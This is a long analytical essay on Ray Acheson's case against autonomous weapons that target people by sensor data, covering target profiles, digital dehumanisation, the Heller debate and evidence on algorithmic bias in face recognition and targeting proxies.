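# Ray Acheson on digital dehumanisation, bias and weapons that target people by sensor data

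## Ray Acheson and how a weapon selects people by sensor data

Ray Acheson is a disarmament campaigner and writer who opposes weapons that use sensors and software to find and attack people. Acheson, who uses they/them pronouns, directs Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which has opposed war since its founding in 1915. Acheson argues that a machine that attacks people because sensor readings fit a stored pattern reduces those people to objects, and that the pattern comes to include prejudices about race, gender and disability. They want states to ban such weapons, and in recent years have asked armed forces to give up artificial intelligence (AI) altogether.

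Anti-Capitalist Resistance's short biography, *Ray Acheson*, adds that they served on the steering group of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. Acheson works on autonomous weapons mainly through Stop Killer Robots, a coalition founded by seven non-governmental organisations in October 2012. Human Rights Watch, one of the seven, has since counted 270 member groups. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems*, WILPF was also a founding member, and the programme has sat on the coalition's steering committee. The programme's staff also publish a daily report from each UN meeting on autonomous weapons. Most of these meetings are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

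### From drone strikes to military AI

Acheson came to the subject through drones. *Sex and drone strikes* (Acheson, Moyes and Nash, 2014), a joint paper of Reaching Critical Will and the British non-profit Article 36, pointed to signs that the United States treated being male as a mark of militancy, both when choosing whom to strike and when counting the dead. Secrecy around the strikes left the actual standards unclear. The three also warned that such blanket categories would set a precedent for weapons that identify targets with less human involvement.

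The chapter "Gender and Bias" applied that argument to autonomous weapons. It appeared in Erin Hunt's *Campaigner's Kit* (2019), a handbook for the coalition's activists dated March 2019. The chapter is sometimes dated 2020, which is the year of the second edition, Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* (2020). Two longer papers followed in October 2020, announced in Reaching Critical Will's *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems* (2020). In *Autonomous weapons and patriarchy*, Acheson treats the weapons as products of wider structures of violence that devalue human life. In *Autonomous weapons and gender-based violence*, they write about sexual violence and the difficulty of holding anyone to account. The book *Abolishing State Violence: A World Beyond Bombs, Borders, and Cages* (2022) discusses weapons alongside borders and prisons.

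On 7 April 2025 WILPF sent the UN a submission by Acheson, *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls for a global prohibition on the military use of AI. On 27 October 2025 Acheson spoke at a UN side event hosted by Germany and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In the talk, *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025), they summarised the argument about bias and asked why states were putting AI into military systems at all.

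Over these eleven years, critics have widened their target from one American practice to a class of weapons and then to a whole technology. Their underlying complaint has changed much less. They object to using an observable trait, such as being a man of a certain age, as a substitute for knowing whether a person is a fighter.

### Autonomous weapons, drones and decision-support systems

Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. No treaty defines the term. In *Gender and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a factsheet from the UN's disarmament research institute, Mohan and Cho (2024) report that states have not agreed on a definition, though most understand the term in roughly this way. Acheson's argument centres on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed or used to target people rather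 than vehicles or missiles.

Acheson (2020), in *A WILPF Guide to Killer Robots*, instead defines autonomous weapons as weapons that operate without meaningful human control, meaning control over when, where and how people use a weapon, against whom, and with what effects. This definition is a problem because it settles a disputed point in advance. Governments disagree about whether an officer has meaningful control after choosing the place, the hours and the kind of target before switching the weapon on, and the plainer definition leaves that question open.

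A remotely piloted drone falls outside both definitions because a person flies it from a distance, picks the target and chooses when to fire. Software may help with all of these tasks. A decision-support system, for example, proposes or ranks targets, but it is not itself an autonomous weapon because a human must approve a target before any action is taken.

How much that "yes" is worth varies. In the 2019 kit the roboticist Noel Sharkey sets out five levels of human control:

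1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement.

Decision support covers levels 2 and 3, and level 5 is an autonomous weapon by any definition. Level 4 is harder to classify because a person is watching, but the attack goes ahead if that person does nothing. Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and level 2 tolerable if the operator has time to think. He rejects the rest, including levels 3 and 4, which still involve a person.

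Israel's Lavender system shows why campaigners care about the lower levels. The April 2025 submission, relying on an investigation by the magazines +972 and Local Call, describes software that marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspects. One of the investigation's sources said the human check took about 20 seconds and consisted of seeing whether the selected person was male. Lavender and American drone strikes are the two military cases in Acheson's October 2025 talk. Lavender was a decision-support system and the drones had human pilots, so any conclusion they support about fully autonomous weapons is an inference from systems in which a person still gave the order. Acheson makes this inference openly, arguing that the assumptions that guided analysts in "signature strikes", attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, could be written directly into a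 weapon's code.

### The target profile

*Target profiles*, an August 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes of Article 36, one of Acheson's co-authors in 2014, gives the clearest account of how that code would work. Moyes begins by contrasting two ways of directing force. A soldier who fires an artillery shell picks a place and a moment, believing the target is there. A soldier who lays a mine picks a kind of thing to hit, and the place and moment of the explosion depend on what comes along.

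Weapons of the second sort all work the same way. Sensors take readings from the surroundings, and software, or a mechanism in simple weapons, compares them with a target profile, which Moyes defines as "the set of conditions under which such a system will apply force". The weapon keeps sensing until the readings meet those conditions, then fires or explodes without a person looking at the readings first.

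The anti-personnel landmine is the simplest case. Its sensor is a pressure plate on a spring, its profile might be "weight greater than 10 kg", and its force is the explosion. In Moyes's illustration, an anti-vehicle mine works the same way, with a threshold of 150 kg and a larger charge. Other existing weapons use the heat and shape of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile. Acheson's submission lists infrared emissions, shape and biometric information as data for targeting people. A profile can be broad enough to fit anybody, such as the heat shape of a human body, or it can use biometric data to select fewer people.

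By this account, landmines and missile-defence systems already belong to the category under discussion. Not every government accepts this. Germany proposed limiting the talks to systems that reason their way to goals nobody has set in advance, which would exclude almost everything now in service. Moyes prefers the wide category because all these systems raise the same difficulty, whether a spring or a neural network makes the comparison.

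A profile is never identical to the intended target, because designers have to describe the target using whatever their sensors can measure. Moyes calls the result "always only an approximation of intent" and draws it as two overlapping circles, one for the things the user means to attack and one for the things that meet the profile's conditions. The circles nearly coincide for a torpedo tuned to the sound of one particular ship, but not for the 10 kg mine, because children, cattle and cars all press hard enough to set it off.

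Designers can adjust the target profile, but a narrow one misses intended targets whose readings are slightly off, and a crude one catches things nobody meant to hit. An unintended strike becomes more likely the longer a weapon stays active and the more things pass its sensors. Moyes therefore thinks a commander must know everything that falls within the profile, including things the weapon isn't meant to hit. For example, a person who launches a weapon that attacks hot engines has to know that buses have hot engines.

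### An invented example: the sentry gun

Acheson's guide notes that the Republic of Korea has mechanised sentries in the demilitarised zone. The gun described here is invented and much simpler than a real one.

Suppose an army mounts a gun on a post at the edge of a field to stop enemy soldiers from crossing. A computer uses images from a thermal camera to check every object inside a marked zone. It fires the gun if an object is warmer than the ground behind it, is taller than it is wide, and has moved since the last image.

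| Person in the zone | Warm | Upright | Moving | Does the gun fire? | Lawful target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier advancing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farmer walking to a tractor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Medic running to a casualty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soldier walking forward, hands raised, to surrender | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soldier lying still behind a rifle | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
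| Soldier lying still, unconscious from a wound | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The computer gets the same three answers for the first four people, but the army may lawfully shoot only one of them. The soldier behind the rifle is a lawful target but is safe. The unconscious soldier is also safe, which is the right result, but not because of the wound. The soldier who wants to surrender could survive by standing still but has no way of knowing that.

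The camera, software and gun all work as designed here. But the profile is based on heat, shape and movement, while the law of armed conflict distinguishes people by their status and conduct: whether someone is a soldier or a civilian, whether a civilian has joined the fighting, and whether a soldier has surrendered or can no longer fight. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Harvard and Human Rights Watch whom Acheson quotes, says that telling these people apart depends on judging their intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language in a particular setting.

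The engineers could add exceptions, such as having the gun hold fire when a shape has its arms above its shoulders or when the camera detects a red cross. Moyes discusses such rules and finds that they have the same problem, because each exception is also a profile. A soldier with a broken arm cannot give the signal, an attacker who has learned the rule can cross the field with both hands up, and the farmer has no emblem to show. The law presumes that a person is a civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, but a gun that spares only people with the right markings requires civilians to prove that they are civilians.

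A better answer for the army is to fence the field and keep civilians out for as long as the gun is on, so that the farmer is no longer at risk. Article 36 accepts that existing law might permit a weapon that targets people as such in those conditions, though states have not explicitly agreed even on this. But the fence does not protect the soldier with raised hands, because he is the sort of person the army expects to find inside it.

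### Where "digital dehumanisation" comes from

The objection to treating people this way is older than the term "digital dehumanisation". In the 2019 kit, Acheson wrote that a weapon relying on infrared emissions, shape or biometric information "reduces people to objects", and Moyes wrote in the same year of people "reduced to certain data points". The coalition was using the term by early 2021. In *Digital Dehumanisation*, Isabelle Jones, then the campaign's outreach manager, wrote that killer robots would process people rather than see them, and used the term for what this would do to human dignity. Digital dehumanisation became a central theme of the coalition's conference in Costa Rica in February 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023).

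*Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), an explainer by Stop Killer Robots researcher Catherine Connolly, gives the fullest definition. It defines digital dehumanisation as the process of reducing people to data and then using that data to make decisions or take actions that harm their lives. Connolly's examples include exam grades, mortgage refusals, welfare fraud flags, wrongful arrests and, at the severe end, autonomous weapons. She accepts that turning information about people into data is not always a problem.

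That concession makes the term harder to apply consistently. On a strict reading, a bank's scoring program dehumanises the applicant it rejects but not the one it accepts, although it processes both in the same way. When campaigners apply the term to weapons, they usually mean that processing people this way is wrong in itself, whoever gets hurt.

Acheson uses the term "digital dehumanisation" but did not coin it. Their April 2025 submission ties it closely to bias, which the coalition's definition does not mention. Acheson and their critics disagree on three points: whether attacking people on the basis of sensor data dehumanises them in a way that other killing in war does not, whether anyone can remove the bias from such targeting, and whether states should ban weapons that target people or write rules for their use.

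## Does treating people as sensor data dehumanise them?

In the invented example, the sentry gun shot three people the army had no right to shoot, and nobody in this debate defends those deaths. It also shot an advancing enemy soldier, who was a lawful target. His case is the real test of the dehumanisation argument because, on the strongest version of that argument, he was wronged too.

### The argument

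Acheson does not set the argument out in numbered steps, but the 2019 chapter "Gender and Bias" and the April 2025 submission together support this version:

1. A weapon that uses a target profile attacks a person because sensor readings match the profile. Nothing else about the person affects the outcome.
2. The weapon cannot understand what a human life is worth, and it cannot hesitate or show mercy.
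3. Anyone who kills a person owes it to that person that a human being, who can understand the worth of a life, makes the judgement to kill.
4. So a weapon that kills people by matching a profile wrongs them, even if they are lawful targets and the weapon is accurate.

In the chapter, Acheson writes that software disembodies targets before the weapon kills them, so part of the harm comes before any shot. In the submission, Acheson writes that targeting by profile turns human beings "into ones and zeroes" and that AI "would not possess mercy or compassion".

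Few people dispute that autonomous weapons currently lack compassion and common sense. Even Kevin Jon Heller (2023), who makes the fullest case against the critics in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts this. The disagreement is about the duty to the victim. Acheson comes closest to stating that duty when they write that the power to decide on force should rest with humans, who have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation.

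Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, offered a reason why an enemy soldier might be owed this. He argued that the targets of a machine have "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy" (quoted in Renic and Schwarz, 2023, *Crimes of Dispassion*). A soldier facing a human enemy can beg for his life, though he may well be killed anyway.

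Campaigners have a practical reason to argue from dignity, because that argument does not weaken as sensors improve. Rosert and Sauer pointed out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that if campaigners object only that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, the weapons become acceptable once machines can.

Acheson also appeals to mercy in a second way, arguing that a human soldier may hold back out of empathy or refuse an order, while a machine would do as its programmers intended. This is a claim about consequences: more people will die if no human can refuse to kill. It could be true even if nobody has a right to be killed by a human rather than a machine, and evidence could count against it. Acheson moves between the two claims without saying so, although they need different kinds of support.

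### Power without vulnerability

Acheson explains the appeal of such weapons through militarised masculinity, a norm that ties being a man to being ready to use violence. On this account, a weapon that kills from far away gives its user power without vulnerability. Acheson describes drone operators as "safely ensconced in their electronic fighting stations thousands of miles away". Violence also becomes abstract, because the user deals with data instead of bodies. The "perfect killing machine" that Acheson fears, without empathy or conscience, is close to a good soldier by the standards of militarised masculinity.

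This may help explain why armed forces want autonomous weapons, though they also have plainer reasons, such as speed and keeping their own troops alive. It does not show that using these weapons wrongs the people they kill. Heller sees nothing shameful in protecting soldiers, and cites the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that it is wrong to order someone to take an unnecessary lethal risk.

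Acheson is more convincing in arguing that a government may go to war more readily if its side can fight without losing anyone, and that people in poorer countries will suffer most of the harm. Heller calls a version of this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks critics have understated it, but he adds that most weapons developed over the past century had the same effect. The two mostly agree here, but this argument is about how often states fight, which is a separate matter from what a weapon does to the person it targets.

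### Signature strikes

Acheson cites American drone strikes as proof that armed forces already kill people because their data match a pattern. Using documents leaked to *The Intercept* in 2015, Acheson describes how the United States collected data from video feeds, spy planes, email, social media and mobile phones, then used algorithms to search it for patterns. In a signature strike, a match was enough to justify an attack, even without firm evidence that the person belonged to an armed group.

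Acheson quotes the scholar Lauren Wilcox's phrase "packages of information that become icons for killable bodies". Acheson also cites Kyle Grayson's argument that the cultural assumptions of people watching a screen affect what they think they see. This is a precedent for weapons that target people by sensor data only if, as Acheson infers, engineers could write such assumptions into a weapon's code.

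In the 2019 chapter, Acheson put the civilian toll of signature strikes in the hundreds, but in the 2025 submission they write of "thousands of civilian casualties" and give no source. "Casualties" can include the wounded, which might account for some of the difference.

The larger problem is that counting deaths from signature strikes requires knowing the reason for each strike. Investigators can visit the site and name the dead, but the record of whether the crew was following a known individual or a pattern is in the attacker's files. Acheson cites no count that separates signature strikes from other drone strikes. Heller has written that the "vast majority" of drone killings are signature strikes. Even if he is right, the civilian total for all drone strikes may be a poor guide to signature strikes, because his statement covers everyone killed, and the proportion of civilians could easily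 differ between strikes on named people and strikes on unidentified people. Without a separate count, "thousands" is a guess about signature strikes, even if it is right for drone strikes as a whole.

The precedent does not depend on the number, though. One person killed because his phone and movements fitted a pattern would show what Acheson means. But a human crew fired the missile, which is awkward for Acheson's argument.

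### Systematic killing

Neil Renic, who works on the ethics of war, and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, make a related argument that draws on a longer history of systematic violence. They use "intensified systematization" to mean violence dominated by calculation, classification and optimisation. They argue that killing with autonomous weapons is always violence of this kind, and that it harms both the people targeted and the people who use the weapons.

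For the people targeted, a fixed category hides the differences between individuals, including those an attacker would need to see to judge whether killing a particular person is just. The person cannot know how his data put him in the category or get out of it. Renic and Schwarz's example is the Second Boer War, in which British forces under Herbert Kitchener swept the country in drives "organised like a sporting shoot". The army measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared women and children off the land along with the guerrillas.

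The people who do the killing also lose some of their moral agency. They stop seeing the targets as fully human, they have authorisation from above, and the work becomes routine. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) gives a current example. Users of Project Maven, an American system that finds and proposes targets, may have to approve as many as 80 an hour, which allows 45 seconds for each. A human is still formally in charge, but it is hard to see what that person could weigh up in that time.

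Renic and Schwarz are answering a common defence of autonomous weapons, that machines do not rage or take revenge. They agree that much atrocity comes from passion, but reply that some of the worst killing in history was cold and orderly, and that a dispassionate machine is more likely to speed up such killing than to prevent it. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) raises the same worry and treats systematic annihilation as a very immediate result of letting machines choose and attack the enemy.

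The history is good evidence that sorting people into categories makes them easier to kill, but weaker evidence that machines add to the problem, because Kitchener's soldiers drove families out even though they could see their faces. Renic and Schwarz also accept that systematic methods in war can be harmless or even useful, since the laws of war are a set of standard rules. Much therefore depends on the category. A profile that fits everyone in a district repeats the colonial pattern far more closely than one that fits armed men inside a fenced military zone.

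### Artillery, torpedoes and mines

Heller argues that none of this is unique to autonomous weapons. The people under a B-52 at 25,000 feet are nameless and faceless to its crew. Gunners who use radar to return enemy fire do not see whom they hit. A Brimstone missile searches for a tank's radar signature after launch, and the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, pursues any submarine within range.

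His list also includes signature strikes, which he and Acheson agree killed people for fitting a pattern. Acheson cites Heller's 2013 article on them, "One Hell of a Killing Machine", with approval in both the submission and the October 2025 talk, treating the strikes as a warning about what machines will do. Heller cites the same article in 2023 for the opposite purpose, treating the strikes as proof that having a human at the controls does not protect people.

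Kahn writes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* that opponents of autonomous weapons have struggled to agree on a property that conflicts with human dignity and is shared by all autonomous weapons but no others. Amanda Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She advises critics not to rely on dignity alone.

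Heller's examples are less like the weapons Acheson opposes than they seem. The torpedo and the missile find their own targets, but they look for submarines and tanks, and the people inside die because of where they are. The gunner's shells kill people in the open, but the gunner chooses the place and the moment. A weapon that searches for human bodies and fires when it finds one combines the missile's ability to find its own target with the shell's use against people. The anti-personnel landmine is the one old weapon that also does this, and most states have banned it. Heller writes that the critics' objections apply to a wide variety of weapons that states have used for decades "without significant ethical objection", but that description doesn't fit the landmine, the old weapon closest to those Acheson opposes.

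This helps Acheson's argument only a little. According to Rosert and Sauer, campaigners against landmines relied on the principle of distinction, the rule that attackers must tell soldiers from civilians. A mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, so the campaign could succeed without settling whether using mines wrongs the soldiers who step on them.

Acheson also doesn't have to show that autonomous weapons are unique. WILPF opposes war, and according to the submission, armed drones have already taken humans too far out of the use of force. Acheson can accept all of Heller's comparisons and condemn bombers and drones as well. Heller's objection is a bigger problem for a government that wants to ban autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity but keep its artillery.

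### Human soldiers as they are

Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and feels the weight of each death. Real soldiers in a firefight mostly want to survive. Those who kill from a distance may feel very little. Heller quotes a drone pilot who found that killing people was "like squashing an ant", and cites studies in which drone crews had much lower rates of post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat.

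The medical evidence is more mixed than the quotation suggests. One study in Heller's footnotes found that pilots of crewed aircraft had even fewer psychiatric symptoms than drone operators, and another found no relevant difference. Trauma is also a poor measure of whether someone recognised a victim as a person. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* contains nearly the opposite claim, that drone crews often watch a target for many minutes or hours, see his wife and children, and come to know him far better than an artillery officer ever could. If so, distance and dehumanisation are less closely linked than Acheson suggests, since drone crews see far more of their targets than gunners do despite being thousands of miles farther away. Acheson's concern fits autonomous weapons better than drones, because there may be nobody watching the people an autonomous weapon targets.

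Heller then asks what a victim gains from being killed by a human. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen has used material on drone killings in Yemen to argue that people suffer more from the prospect of death by machine. Heller answers that this evidence concerns machines in general, and that a person under a falling missile cannot know whether a human or a computer launched it. Some people might prefer the computer, because knowing that a human could have shown pity and chose not to may add to their anguish, and because a more accurate weapon may kill at once. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* similarly suggests that precise weapons might reduce the indignity of a slow death from wounds.

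These are good replies to the claim that victims suffer more, but they do not answer the claim that somebody owed the victim a human judgement, because people can be wronged without feeling it. A man whose friend secretly reads his diary has a complaint even if he never finds out. Heller acknowledges this, saying of the most uncompromising versions, "There is no way to rebut such arguments." He objects that someone who holds that machine killing is always wrong must forbid it even where it would save civilians. He cites an example from Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, in which autonomous weapons cut civilian casualties in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. Those three think that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, but they allow that the reduction in casualties might outweigh this objection.

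The example suggests that the duty can be outweighed. It is plausible that the soldier in the field was wronged when the gun shot him, but much harder to believe that avoiding such wrongs is worth 9,000 civilian casualties. Acheson would reject the choice because they do not think the machines would prevent any casualties.

### The exchange of May 2025

The *Harvard National Security Journal*, which had published Heller's article, ran a set of replies to it in 2025. Schwarz and Renic deny that the critics' case depends on soldiers being good. They object to a machine taking over a role that has always rested on human judgement. A soldier who fires into a suspected enemy position does not know whom he will hit, but he knows what a person is and what it means to kill one. Schwarz and Renic also deny that writing a rule in advance is the same as deciding in the moment.

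Schwarz and Renic then criticise Heller's evidence. He supported his optimism about machine vision with an accuracy rate of 94.78 per cent, which came from a Chinese company's system for sorting pictures of consumer goods. He also cited a figure of nearly 95 per cent from a promotional video for a scanner that looks for hidden weapons in places like shopping malls. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that autonomous weapons will morally outperform humans "an article of faith".

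The journal published Heller's (2025) reply, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a day later. He concedes that companies' claims deserve suspicion. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon complies with the law of war there at least as well as human soldiers do. He thinks autonomous weapons could meet this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. If they never do, he says he will "happily become a card-carrying member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". He complains that his critics never explain why a human's understanding of death should lead to less killing, and that nothing could prove them wrong.

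That last complaint is only partly fair. No experiment could refute a claim about what one person owes another, or Heller's own premise that the number of civilians who die matters more than how the killing happens. But Acheson's claim that AI "will expand, not limit, violence" is a forecast, and Heller is entitled to ask for evidence. The evidence from drones concerns weapons with human pilots. Both sides' arguments about accuracy rates will date quickly because machine vision keeps improving.

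### Surveys of public support

Psychologists use "dehumanisation" to mean something they can measure, and Paul Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, tries to connect that meaning to digital dehumanisation. He distinguishes likening people to animals, which works through contempt and disgust, from likening them to objects or data, which works through cold indifference. He equates the second with digital dehumanisation. He writes that scholars had often claimed that new weapons win public support by dehumanising their targets, but that nobody had tested this claim.

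Lushenko and his co-authors designed a survey experiment and registered it in advance. They describe American drone strikes to a representative sample of Americans, varying how words or pictures present the target and whether an operator or a machine has the authority to strike. They repeat the survey with a representative sample of Israelis to see whether the war in Gaza affects the answers. Lushenko expects that pictures reducing people to objects will have more effect than words likening them to animals. His November 2025 article sets out the design but gives no sample size or results.

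Lushenko's paper summarises two earlier studies by his team. Changing a target's skin colour or location did not raise Americans' support for a strike, and changing the target's sex, gender role or race made little difference. Support was highest in the control groups, where the researchers did not vary these details. Lushenko infers that how much people know about a target may affect whether they approve of the strike. This fits Acheson's view that killing becomes easier once the person is no longer seen, although the control groups had not seen anyone presented as data.

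The new experiment measures public opinion in two countries whose forces carry out such strikes. If people approve of strikes more readily when the target is a shape on a screen, or when a machine decides, that would give some support to Acheson's claim that these weapons make it easier to go to war. Testing what Renic and Schwarz say about the people who kill would require studying drone crews and targeting staff. No survey could settle whether using the gun wronged the soldier in the field, because people can approve of something that is wrong.

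## How bias enters targeting, and whether it can be removed

The argument from dignity applies to anyone a machine might kill. Acheson's argument about bias concerns which people it would kill, and researchers can measure much more of it. Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how a system treats groups of people, arising from its data, its design or its use. Acheson describes three ways for it to get into a weapon, though they do not separate them:

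1. Error: the system misreads some groups more often than others.
2. Proxy: the system treats a trait, such as being male, as a sign that someone is a fighter.
3. Design: somebody deliberately programs the system to hunt members of a group.

The difference matters because better software reduces errors but doesn't fix a bad proxy, and it makes a weapon built to hunt a group more dangerous. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines bias as unintentional, which excludes deliberate design. At SIPRI's side event two months later, Acheson called the report helpful but added that a machine's bias might "not be a mistake at all".

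### Errors in recognising faces

*The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, gives a harmless example of how errors can fall on minorities. Google trained a program on people's drawings of shoes. Most people drew plain shoes or trainers and a few drew high heels, so the program classed high heels as "not shoes". Machine learning tends to ignore whatever is rare in its training examples, and when the examples are people, the rare ones may belong to an ethnic minority.

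The best-known measurement of this is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They ran photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three northern European countries through commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that label a face as male or female. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, mislabelling between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of them, compared with at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. In *The risks of autonomous weapons* (2022), Díaz Figueroa and colleagues ask readers to imagine a weapon with the same gap in accuracy.

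The programs tested are old now, and they labelled faces as male or female without identifying anyone. A weapon sent after a named person would have to match a face to a stored photograph, which Buolamwini and Gebru did not test. Their result is more relevant to a weapon set to attack only men, which might misclassify a darker-skinned woman as a man.

Buolamwini and Gebru studied only faces in *Gender Shades*, but in both of Acheson's 2025 texts a single footnote to the paper supports the claims that face recognition works poorly for people of colour, that voice recognition works poorly for women and for accents from outside North America, that software labels anyone photographed in a kitchen as a woman, and that people were denied bail because of a program's risk scores.

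Two of the other claims have support elsewhere. In *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Chandler (2021) cites a 2016 test in which speech software was 70 per cent more likely to recognise men's speech accurately than women's. She also cites a ProPublica investigation from the same year, which found that a program for predicting reoffending put Black Americans in the high-risk category twice as often. Acheson cites this investigation too, but for a separate claim about predictive policing. Acheson offers nothing else on the kitchen photographs.

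### The newest NIST figures

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the accuracy of most face recognition algorithms varied between demographic groups. Its newest figures come from *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated on 22 December 2025. Testers search for photographs of about 654,000 people in a gallery of about 350,000 people and count how often a program matches someone to a different person. They compare the results for men and women from four regions of the world.

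The gaps in false match rates vary widely across NIST's examples. In one, the rate is about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. In another, it is about 19 times higher for West African women. In another, the gap is no more than threefold.

Some of this comes from the gallery, since a program has more chances to confuse a woman with a stranger when the gallery holds more women who look like her. This gallery has 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, but that ratio of about three to one explains little of a 200-fold gap. It cannot explain the West African figure, because the gallery has only 10,675 West African women. NIST warns that the numbers do not carry over to other galleries. Still, the examples differ enough to suggest that an army that cared about the problem could buy a much better program than the worst one.

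It would then have to use that program in much worse conditions than NIST's tests, where the search photographs are similar to visa pictures. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), error rates have roughly halved every two years in some tests with cooperative subjects, but accuracy is much lower on surveillance images, and the gaps between groups seem to be larger there. By March 2026 the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail because a program had matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police could have questioned the match but arrested him without corroborating evidence.

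None of this evidence comes from weapons, and Díaz Figueroa and colleagues concede that nobody has documented such bias in autonomous weapons. Biometric Update's *In a military context, bias in AI reflects the decisions* (2024) reports that the researcher Ingvild Bode expects the same bias in military systems, because armed forces increasingly work with civilian technology companies and use the same techniques. That expectation is reasonable for a weapon that recognises faces, but weaker for one that relies on heat and outline, like the hypothetical sentry gun, because skin colour makes almost no difference to a thermal camera.

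### Disability

Such a camera does detect the outline of a body and the way it moves. Acheson regularly lists disability among the grounds of bias, but acknowledges in the April 2025 submission that it deals mostly with gender. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues analyse disability more fully. A deaf person cannot obey a spoken warning, and a blind person cannot see a warning light. Someone with a psychosocial disability may shout, freeze or move suddenly, and software may classify that as a threat. Wheelchairs and crutches change a person's height, speed and reactions.

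Soldiers and police officers already make these mistakes. In Cameroon, soldiers shot a 43-year-old man with intellectual and hearing impairments because he did not answer their questions. Israeli police in Jerusalem shot dead an autistic Palestinian man on his way to an educational institution, allegedly because he did not respond as they expected. During Israel's operation Protective Edge in Gaza, warnings by telephone and leaflet were less likely to reach disabled people, 23 of whom died. In Colombia, army personnel deliberately killed people with intellectual disabilities after tricking them into "enlisting", then presented them as enemies who had died in combat. A Colombian tribunal found that up to 6,402 people were killed and falsely presented as combat deaths, but it does not record how many of them were disabled.

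All of these were human decisions, which complicates the case against machines. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues reply that humans can at least be held accountable, but their own figures offer little support. By 2021 Colombia had recognised only eleven people as criminally responsible for war crimes. A stronger reply is that a fault in a program can affect far more people than one soldier's prejudice, because every weapon that runs the program has the same fault.

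Bias can also make an attack on a person less likely. The sentry gun fires only at upright shapes, so a person in a wheelchair might well escape it. But Bruun and Bo (2025) warn in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that if few wheelchair users appear in the training pictures, a program that looks for civilians near a target may not detect them, and a commander may then approve a strike that seems safer than it is. War also makes the data outdated. SIPRI cites a rise in the share of people with disabilities from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during conflict.

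Adding more pictures of disabled people to the training data would help a system recognise wheelchairs. It would help less with interpreting disabled people's behaviour, because disability covers too many conditions for any fixed set of categories to capture.

### Being male as a sign of being a fighter

A system can recognise everyone perfectly and still attack the wrong people if its criteria for choosing targets are wrong. Acheson's main example is the assumption, familiar from American signature strikes, that a man of fighting age is a fighter.

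Acheson calls acting on this assumption gender-based violence against men, even if the attacker doesn't hate men or want to kill them for being men. It is enough that the attacker harms a man using his gender, in Acheson's words, "not as the motivation for the attack but as a proxy". Acheson adds that the practice treats men's lives as more expendable and leaves civilian men more exposed to forced recruitment, detention and summary execution. It also casts women as weak and in need of protection, which helps keep them out of political authority.

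Taken literally, this broad use of the term covers an analyst who gives a person's sex a little weight among twenty other clues, and few people would call that violence against men. But the arithmetic supports Acheson's underlying complaint. Suppose a town has 5,000 inhabitants, half of them male, and all 50 of its fighters are men. Learning that somebody is male raises the chance that he is a fighter from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, and the other 98 per cent of the men are civilians.

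A machine learning system can pick up this assumption without anyone writing it down. Chandler considers a system trained on records from the war in Afghanistan, where age and gender were among the criteria for an acceptable target. The system would probably learn to treat men of military age as targets, including civilians. Deleting "male" from the data might not help, since clothing or the presence of a weapon can also indicate gender.

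Other proxies fail in similar ways. Bruun and Bo point out that migrant workers also use prepaid phone cards, which might look like a sign of membership in an armed group. A group of men with rifles may be going to a hunt or a festival. The risk is highest when the enemy wears no uniform, because the designers must then rely on assumptions about how fighters behave.

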